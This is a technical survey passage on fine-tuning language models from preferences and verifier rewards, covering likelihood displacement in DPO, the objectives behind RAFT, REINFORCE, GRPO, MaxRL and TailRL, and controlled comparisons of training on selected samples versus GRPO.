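A loss on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. BoNBoN corrects this with an SFT term, which always pushes the winner's probability up. Suppose a preferred response starts with a log-probability of −20 and a rejected one with −22, and training lowers them to −25 and −42. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, but the preferred response is now less than 1% as likely as before. The probability it lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

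Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it with one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" gained much of what "No" lost. The effect can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost almost all of its probability, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

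Their explanation starts from the way a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, $W_y$ for token $y$, and the model compares these vectors with its internal representation of the text so far. In the single-token case, training on a pair raises the log-probability of another token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

up to a constant that is the same for every such token. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. For "No" and "Never" that probably includes their negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

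For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these representations over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall. They trained models by DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each set covering a different range of the score. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the sets with low scores they gained probability, so displacement depends heavily on the data.

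Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The training shifted probability away from refusals in general, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Other researchers give different causes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces the fall to a "squeezing effect", which occurs when training keeps pushing down a rejected response that is already very unlikely. Because that response has little probability left to lose, the update instead shifts probability from nearly all other responses to the one that is already most likely. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises a KL-divergence argument. Over samples from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$,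 which is never positive. If the preferred responses resemble the reference model's own output, as they do after SFT on those same responses, their average log-probability cannot rise. This argument cannot be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not been through SFT.

Interactions between training examples may add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on one pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. But the step also changes the probabilities of similar responses, and over a large dataset these side effects can work against one another.

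Research on this problem has continued. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that DPO lowered the model's confidence in all the code responses it tracked, except the one the model already rated most likely. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push against a rejected response only once it has become very unlikely, on the grounds that many rejected responses are still informative before then. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to directions in which the loss curves steeply and adjusts the optimiser to counter them.

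RRHF is less prone to the squeezing effect because its ranking loss stops lowering a response's probability once the order is right. Its SFT term also trains directly on the best response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. Selecting pairs this way matters most when all K responses come from the same model, because such responses are often nearly alike.

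## What training on selected samples maximises

RAFT applies the supervised learning loss to samples that the policy generates and a reward selects. It can therefore be described as supervised learning or as reinforcement learning, but comparing the gradients removes most of the ambiguity. When a verifier supplies the reward and the samples come from the current policy, supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses is a policy-gradient update. The selection rule determines how much weight each prompt gets, and therefore what the training maximises.

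### The gradient of the pass rate

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. If a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, the average reward on a prompt is its pass rate $p$, the total probability of all the correct responses. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the pass rate is

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = p\, g, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \text{ correct}\right]$$

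Here $g$ is the average gradient over the correct responses. An SFT step on correct responses sampled from the current policy moves in the same direction, because the SFT loss on a response is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates $\nabla p$ from samples. It generates K responses, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward, and divides the sum by K. Incorrect responses have zero reward, so they add nothing to the sum. Most implementations also subtract a baseline from the rewards, which gives incorrect responses a negative weight. A fixed baseline reduces the noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged, since $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

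Dividing $\nabla p$ by $p$ gives $g$, so $g$ is the gradient of $\log p$. SFT on fresh correct responses therefore maximises the average of $\log p$, provided every prompt has the same total weight.

Suppose the pass rate is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and $g$ has the same length for both. The gradient of the average pass rate multiplies $g$ by 0.5 on the first prompt and by 0.01 on the second, so the easy prompt counts 50 times as much. In the gradient of the average log pass rate, the two count equally. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the weak signal from hard prompts "gradient starvation" and explains that SFT avoids it because it in effect sets the probability of success to 1.

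The assumption of equal lengths fails for very easy prompts. As $p$ approaches 1, $g$ shrinks to zero because there is nothing left to gain.

### Pooling the correct responses

The prompts are no longer weighted equally if the program puts all correct responses into one training set. With 100 samples per prompt, the set would contain about 50 responses to the easy prompt and one to the hard prompt, so the ratio is again 50 to 1.

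*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves in general that if $N_+$ of $N$ samples are correct, the REINFORCE gradient is $N_+/N$ times the gradient of SFT on the pooled correct samples. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the example, 51 of the 200 samples are correct, so REINFORCE would take a step about a quarter as long as SFT's.

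Limiting the number of responses per prompt, as ReST-EM does, therefore changes the objective as well as the balance of the dataset. Training shifts from maximising the average pass rate towards maximising the average of $\log p$.

### Why the logarithm?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each of these algorithms maximises the average of $h(p)$ over prompts, where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$. For GRPO, in an idealised case with very many samples, $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. For training on the average gradient of the correct responses, $h$ is close to $\log p$.

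An exact version for the logarithm samples responses to a prompt until $B$ of them are correct, then takes an SFT step on those $B$. Each is a random draw from the policy's correct responses, so their average gradient is an unbiased estimate of $g$. The drawback is that this takes $B/p$ samples on average. For $B = 4$, that is 8 samples for the prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and 400 for the one with a pass rate of 0.01.

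Davis and Recht doubt that the logarithm has a rigorous justification. In ordinary supervised learning, maximising the log-probability of the given answers is maximum likelihood, a standard principle of statistics. They argue that this interpretation does not carry over naturally when many responses to a prompt are correct, and they see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the pass rate itself. With only one prompt, maximising any increasing $h$ is the same problem. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model would maximise the objective for every increasing $h$ by answering every prompt correctly.

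Real models fall short of that, so the choice still affects what they learn. Suppose training can raise one pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 or another from 0.5 to 0.6, but not both. The second gain is ten times as large in pass rate, but the first is almost four times as large in $\log p$ (0.69 compared with 0.18). A developer whose users see one response per question has reason to prefer the second. The first is more attractive if training will continue, because the model can learn from a hard prompt only if it sometimes solves it.

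*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) identifies the factor $1/p$ that separates the two gradients as a main reason why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning. SFT on a human demonstration is the special case in which only one exact response counts as correct, so $p$ is the probability of that response and $1/p$ can be enormous. The problem should be much smaller with a model's own samples, because $p$ is then the total probability of all correct responses, and a prompt with a pass rate far below $1/K$ seldom yields a correct sample.

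### MaxRL

Sampling until enough responses are correct is impractical for hard prompts. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead sample a fixed number of responses, K, for each prompt. Their method, MaxRL, differs from REINFORCE only in dividing the sum of the gradients by the number of correct responses, $S$, rather than by K. A prompt with no correct response contributes nothing.

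The objective behind this change comes from a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. REINFORCE maximises only the first term, pass@1. Dividing by $S$ gives an unbiased estimate of the first $K$ terms.

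The proof is short. Whenever at least one response is correct, the average gradient over the correct ones has expected value $g$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so the expected update is $(1-(1-p)^K)\,g$. On the other side, the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. Dividing by $k$ and adding up the first K terms gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p = \frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}\, \nabla p = \left(1-(1-p)^K\right) g$$

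More samples would give REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same objective. In MaxRL, more samples also change the objective, bringing it closer to $\log p$.

Choosing one correct response at random gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all of them. If RAFT uses a verifier and skips prompts without a correct response, its first gradient step therefore follows the MaxRL objective, but with more noise. The table gives the factor that multiplies $g$ for the two example prompts.

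| Method | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or SFT on pooled correct responses | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 to 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 to 1 |
| MaxRL or one correct response, K = 8 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 13 to 1 |
| MaxRL or one correct response, K = 16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 7 to 1 |
| MaxRL or one correct response, K = 128 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Exact $\log p$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |

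The version of MaxRL that Tajwar and colleagues tested subtracts the average gradient of all K samples to reduce noise. If S of the K responses are correct, each correct response has weight $1/S - 1/K$ and each incorrect one has weight $-1/K$. With 2 correct responses out of 16, these weights are 0.44 and −0.06. The experiments therefore test the weighting of prompts in a method that also learns from rejected samples, and they provide no direct evidence for SFT on selected samples alone.

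The first experiment used image classification on ImageNet, where ordinary supervised training computes $\log p$ exactly and maximises it. REINFORCE barely improved a ResNet-50 even with 1,024 samples per image. MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of samples rose.

In a second experiment, a transformer with about 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes to find paths through them. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. When a 360-million-parameter language model trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 and was still improving at the end.

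The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with K = 16 and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. At large $k$, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct responses, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result.

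Hard prompts may not account for all of this advantage. At K = 16, the table shows only a moderate difference between MaxRL and GRPO on hard prompts, but a much larger one on prompts that the model almost always solves. Idealised GRPO multiplies $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 at pass rates of both 0.01 and 0.99. MaxRL multiplies it by about 15 at 0.01 and by 1 at 0.99. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that GRPO's emphasis on very easy prompts contributes to its loss of pass@k, but they leave a detailed test to later work.

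### Rewards on a continuous scale

MaxRL needs a reward that is either right or wrong. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous rewards by treating every possible threshold as a pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr\left(r(x,y) > \tau\right) d\tau$$

Without the logarithm, this integral would be the average reward. With a verifier, every threshold τ separates correct responses from incorrect ones, so the integral reduces to $\log p$. The gradient of the integral is again a series, with the average reward of best-of-$k$ selection in place of pass@k.

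To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses whose rewards exceed it. A response's weight is its total credit across all thresholds below its reward. Four responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have weights of 0.03, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.71. The best response gets 79% of the total weight, compared with 60% if weights were proportional to reward and 100% in RAFT. TailRL then subtracts the average weight, which makes the weights of the other three responses negative. Unlike RAFT's ranking, TailRL's weights depend on the scale of the reward, because stretching part of the scale gives the thresholds there more influence.

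TailRL's benefits were largest when good responses were rare. In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues started from policies whose rates of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.01% to about 1%. TailRL learned reliably from the weakest policies, whereas GRPO and RLOO did not, and the methods performed similarly from the stronger ones. In a task that required clicking on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 samples on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 samples on a 7-billion-parameter one.

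In the last experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote C++ programs to make them faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 2.1% of the rewrites were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. The model trained with TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. The best of its 1,024 samples ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

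GRPO and RLOO therefore did worse even on average reward, which they are meant to maximise. A policy with the highest possible average reward would also write faster programs. The logarithm helped here by keeping rare successes influential long enough for the policy to learn from them. This is a better argument for using it than the analogy with maximum likelihood.

### SFT as a lower bound on the pass rate

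The equations so far describe a gradient step on fresh samples. RAFT usually takes many steps on each batch, and after the first one the samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what SFT maximises from then on. They start by writing the current pass rate as an average over the old policy's responses:

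$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Every positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the resulting proof for right-or-wrong rewards. Applying the inequality to the probability ratio gives

$$p \;\ge\; p_{\text{old}}\,(1 + A), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \,\middle|\, y \text{ correct}\right]$$

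Only $A$ depends on the current policy. SFT on the old policy's correct responses maximises $A$ and so raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The factor $p_{\text{old}}$ gives easy prompts more weight, so over many prompts the bound corresponds to SFT on the pooled correct responses.

The bound is exact when the two policies are equal and loosens as they move apart. Suppose the old pass rate is 0.2. If training doubles the probability of every correct response, the pass rate becomes 0.40, but the bound guarantees only 0.34. If training triples those probabilities, the pass rate becomes 0.60, but the bound guarantees only 0.42.

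Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequences with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If the old policy pulls each equally often, the successful attempts include twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT on these successes produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would get 1. Repeating the sampling and training would gradually correct this error. Each round doubles the ratio of right pulls to left pulls, so after three rounds the policy pulls right 8 times out of 9 and gets an average reward of 0.94.

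The paper's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, keeps the same samples and multiplies the loss on each by $q(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is a recent copy of the policy being trained. Responses that have become more likely under the policy count more, and in the example the policy learns to always pull right. The weights can become extreme for long responses, so the method limits their size. It also needs the old policy's probabilities.

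If $q$ is the current policy, the weighted gradient is the gradient of the pass rate. Tightening this bound therefore leads to the objective that MaxRL was designed to replace. According to both papers, plain SFT on selected samples can be improved, but they differ on what it should approximate.

The main language-model test of importance-weighted SFT does not settle the disagreement. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning examples from another model. Importance weighting gave 66.7% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on MATH-500 they were almost equal. Qin and Springenberg did not have access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the examples,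 so they substituted those of the model they were about to train, which made the weights only a rough approximation of the ones in the theory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used the method as a baseline and reported better final results with its own approach, which restricts how far each update can move the policy.

### Expectation-maximisation and the number of samples

The equal weighting of prompts has its own lower bound, which comes from expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. EM alternates between inferring the hidden part with the current model and refitting the model to the result. Here the correct answer is known, but the reasoning that leads to it is hidden.

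In the first step, the E-step, the program needs samples of reasoning from the current policy, given that the answer is correct. It can obtain them by generating responses and discarding the incorrect ones. The second step, the M-step, is SFT on the responses that remain. The corresponding bound is

$$\log p \;\ge\; \log p_{\text{old}} + A$$

with the same $A$ as before, but without the factor $p_{\text{old}}$ in front of it. Each prompt now counts equally. For a single prompt, this bound is also at least as tight as the previous one, because it guarantees a pass rate of $p_{\text{old}}\,e^A$ and $e^A \ge 1 + A$. When training doubles or triples the probability of every correct response, it is exact.

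Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, use this interpretation to decide how many responses to generate for each prompt. They point out that generating the same number of responses, K, for every prompt makes the gradient estimate noisy for hard prompts, because it depends on very few correct responses.

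If prompt $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ samples, and the gradients of its correct responses have typical length $G_i$, then the variance of its estimated gradient is at most about $G_i^2/(n_i p_i)$. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of these variances is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. With equal gradient lengths, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 would get about seven times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.5.

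Some prompts are beyond the model's ability or have a wrong reference answer, and this formula would waste samples on them. Yao and colleagues therefore use

$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

with α = 0.001 and β = 2. With equal gradient lengths, the most samples then go to prompts with a pass rate of about 3%. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% gets 2.1 times as many as one with 50%, and a prompt with 0.1% gets fewer than either. The refinement is thus more cautious about hard prompts than the theory behind it.

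GVM-RAFT first samples a few responses per prompt to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$. It then uses these estimates to distribute the main sampling budget, and repeats the estimate after about ten training steps. Yao and colleagues built it on a version of RAFT that limits the size of updates as PPO does. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 39.6% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for equal sampling. The same allocation raised GRPO's average from 38.1% to 40.4%, so the idea is useful beyond selection methods. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 0.1 points for RAFT and 0.8 for GRPO.

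Yao and colleagues also report that the smaller model learned two to four times as fast, measured in training steps. In the run with a twofold speedup, the program generated 8 responses per prompt to estimate difficulty and then an average of 8 more for training. Estimating difficulty therefore roughly doubled the text generated in each round, which would cancel most of the saving in generation but not the saving in training steps.

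## What the rejected samples would have taught

The largest RAFT runs trained on one response in 32 and discarded the rest. GRPO also trains on the failures. Two controlled studies have compared GRPO with training only on selected responses. One found almost no gap, and the other found a gap of about ten points.

### How GRPO uses a failed response

GRPO samples K responses to a prompt, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage

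$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Every token of the response gets the same advantage, and the update limits changes in token probability as PPO does.

Suppose a verifier gives two of eight responses a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct responses more likely and the six incorrect ones less likely.

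| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome always counts more. A single success on a hard prompt has seven times the weight of each failure, as does a single failure on an easy prompt relative to each success.

When all eight responses to a prompt are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. This happens to 92% of groups at a pass rate of 1% or 99%, but to fewer than 1% at a pass rate of 50%. GRPO therefore trains mostly on prompts that the model sometimes solves, without anyone having to select them.

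Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 has no such filter. If four responses to a prompt are all wrong, it lowers the probability of all four. At a pass rate of 1%, 96% of groups of four are all wrong. The updates from these groups nearly cancel out when averaged over many batches, but in any one batch they are as large as the useful updates, so they add noise.

### A comparison with fresh samples

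In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT, which Xiong and his co-author Dong had helped introduce two years earlier, with several reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics. The team drew prompts from a set of about 860,000 problems, sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts per round, and tuned every algorithm. Their version of RAFT keeps every response the verifier marks correct, not just one.

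They also tested RAFT++, which adds two parts of PPO. Let $s_t$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the response. RAFT++ replaces the log-probability of each token in a correct response with

$$\min\big(s_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely than when it was sampled. At the first gradient step on a batch, all ratios are 1 and RAFT++ is identical to RAFT. The two can differ only in later steps, when the model has changed slightly since generating the samples.

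The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks, MATH-500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. Each round of iterative DPO applies the DPO loss to new pairs from the model.

| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
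| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |

RAFT++ never trains on failures, yet it comes within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 points on the LLaMA model. On Olympiad Bench, the Qwen model scored higher with RAFT++ than with GRPO, 43.3% against 42.2%. On LLaMA, REINFORCE, which does train on failures, did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues report one figure per algorithm and no spread between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

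The 3.8-point difference between RAFT and RAFT++ on Qwen is more informative. RAFT++ handles stale samples as GRPO does, with clipped importance ratios, and this change removed most of the gap between selection and GRPO. The clipping seems essential, since a version with unclipped ratios did worse than plain RAFT.

### Prompts that the model always fails

To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE in several ways and trained the LLaMA model with each version.

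| Change to REINFORCE | Effect |
|---|---|
| Drop prompts with only correct responses | Little improvement |
| Drop prompts with only wrong responses | Large gain in reward |
| Drop both kinds | Slightly more reward, steadier entropy |
| Drop both kinds and divide rewards by their standard deviation | Little further gain |
| Subtract the prompt's mean reward | No gain in reward, more drift from the starting model |

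They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it implicitly removes prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. Reinforce-Rej, which also removes prompts whose answers are all correct, matches GRPO's accuracy in the table above and stays closer to the starting model.

The last row does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting the mean reward gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so that version also ignores all-wrong prompts, yet its reward did not improve. It differs from Reinforce-Rej in how it weights mixed groups. With one correct response out of four, Reinforce-Rej uses weights of 1, −1, −1 and −1, while subtracting the mean gives 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Dropping all-wrong prompts clearly helped REINFORCE, but the ablation doesn't establish that it explains all of GRPO's better performance.

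Reinforce-Rej still learns from failures whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect responses. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) mistakenly describes it as excluding negative samples.

### Why entropy falls without failures

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but its entropy also fell much faster on both models. Once entropy was low, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of exploration, since a model that keeps writing nearly the same solution seldom finds a better one.

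Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, explain the fall by the way an update changes the raw scores of the possible next tokens. If the model sampled token $y$ and the response earned $R = 1$ or $R = -1$, the scores change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = -R\,\pi_y\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

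Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model samples the most likely one. If the response is correct, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.689, 0.226 and 0.085. The other two tokens lose probability even if they would also have led to a correct answer. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the response is wrong, the probabilities become 0.504, 0.383 and 0.113, and entropy rises to 0.96. Most of the probability lost by the first token goes to the second, because it was already more likely than the third.

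Whether entropy rises or falls depends on how likely the penalised token was. If the model had sampled the third token and failed, the same step would have given probabilities of 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088, and entropy would have fallen slightly, to 0.87. This is a mild form of the squeezing effect seen with DPO. Training on failures raises entropy only when the failures consist mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

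Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on only its successes and only its failures, using 7,500 problems and K = 8. Entropy on test problems fell quickly with successes only, stayed close to the base model's with failures only, and was in between with GRPO and PPO. Single-attempt accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 74.1% with successes only, 75.7% with failures only and 76.3% with GRPO. Training only on successes lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 96.9% to 91.2%.

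A model can therefore improve without training on any correct responses, provided that it already gives them a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues caution that their results depend on a strong starting model. Samineni and colleagues found that training only on failures left two small Qwen models at 0% on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given result, although the same method worked well on GSM8K.

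Xiong and colleagues also changed the entropy directly by raising the upper clipping limit of RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets tokens in correct responses gain more probability in each round. Entropy then stayed steadier, and the LLaMA model did better late in training. This is evidence that low entropy limited RAFT++'s performance, and that a model can get some of the benefit of failed samples without training on them.

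More recent work supports the pattern but complicates the explanation. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, where entropy dropped rapidly when the model trained only on successes and stayed higher when it trained only on failures. In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), however, a reweighted signal from failures reduced entropy while accuracy improved, and a bonus that raised entropy everywhere brought no comparable gain. So whether more entropy helps depends on which alternatives remain likely.

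### A comparison with one fixed set of samples

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, asked whether selection could match GRPO given the same prompts and verifier. The task was to solve generated counting problems, such as taking the integers from 3 to 51, keeping the multiples of 8, squaring them and reporting the median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the base model once, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each using eight new responses to each of eight prompts. On sets of 100 prompts, both methods therefore had 19,200 responses. RFT had the advantage of tuning, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for each of three prompt sets (27 runs) but used an existing GRPO recipe without tuning it.

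The three prompt sets were easy, mixed and curated. The curated set contained the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. The table gives percentage accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
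| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Chaudhry registered the comparison on curated prompts before any training, with a prediction and a criterion for success. He added the comparisons on the other two prompt sets after seeing the test results. GRPO generated more responses than RFT on curated prompts (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead over RFT was similar on the other two sets, where both methods generated the same number of responses.

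The token limit could have distorted the result, since any response that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. GRPO's responses reached the limit more often, so the rule put GRPO at a disadvantage. Even if every truncated RFT response had been correct and every truncated GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, too many for a firm conclusion.

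Rewarding answers for being in the required format, whether or not they were correct, lowered accuracy to 63.7%, so GRPO's gain did not come only from better formatting. RFT's benefit is harder to establish. RFT raised accuracy on responses sampled at temperature 1 from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the format reward raised this accuracy to 60.3%.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On these, the base model scored 29.0%, GRPO trained on mixed prompts scored 58.0%, and no version of RFT averaged more than 29.7%. RFT had few responses to hard problems to learn from. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses that RFT kept. GRPO made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve problems that the base model couldn't. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO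 models solved about 96%.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The studies differ in much more than the algorithm they favour:

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Source of samples for selection | Current policy, every round | Base model, once |
| Training prompts | About 860,000 | 73 or 100 |
| Responses per prompt for selection | 4 per round | 192 |
| Limits on probability ratios in selection | In RAFT++ | None |
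| Task | Competition and school mathematics | Generated counting problems |
| Tuning | All algorithms | RFT only |

Chaudhry tested whether GRPO did better because it implicitly filters out prompts with uniform results. If so, RFT should have improved when trained on the curated set, as he had predicted in his registration. Instead, it scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. This does not conflict with Xiong and colleagues' ablation, because all-wrong prompts harm an algorithm that lowers the probability of failed responses, and RFT never trains on those responses. Curation also removed useful data. It dropped 20 hard prompts that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, though at least 15 of them had a correct response among the 192 samples.

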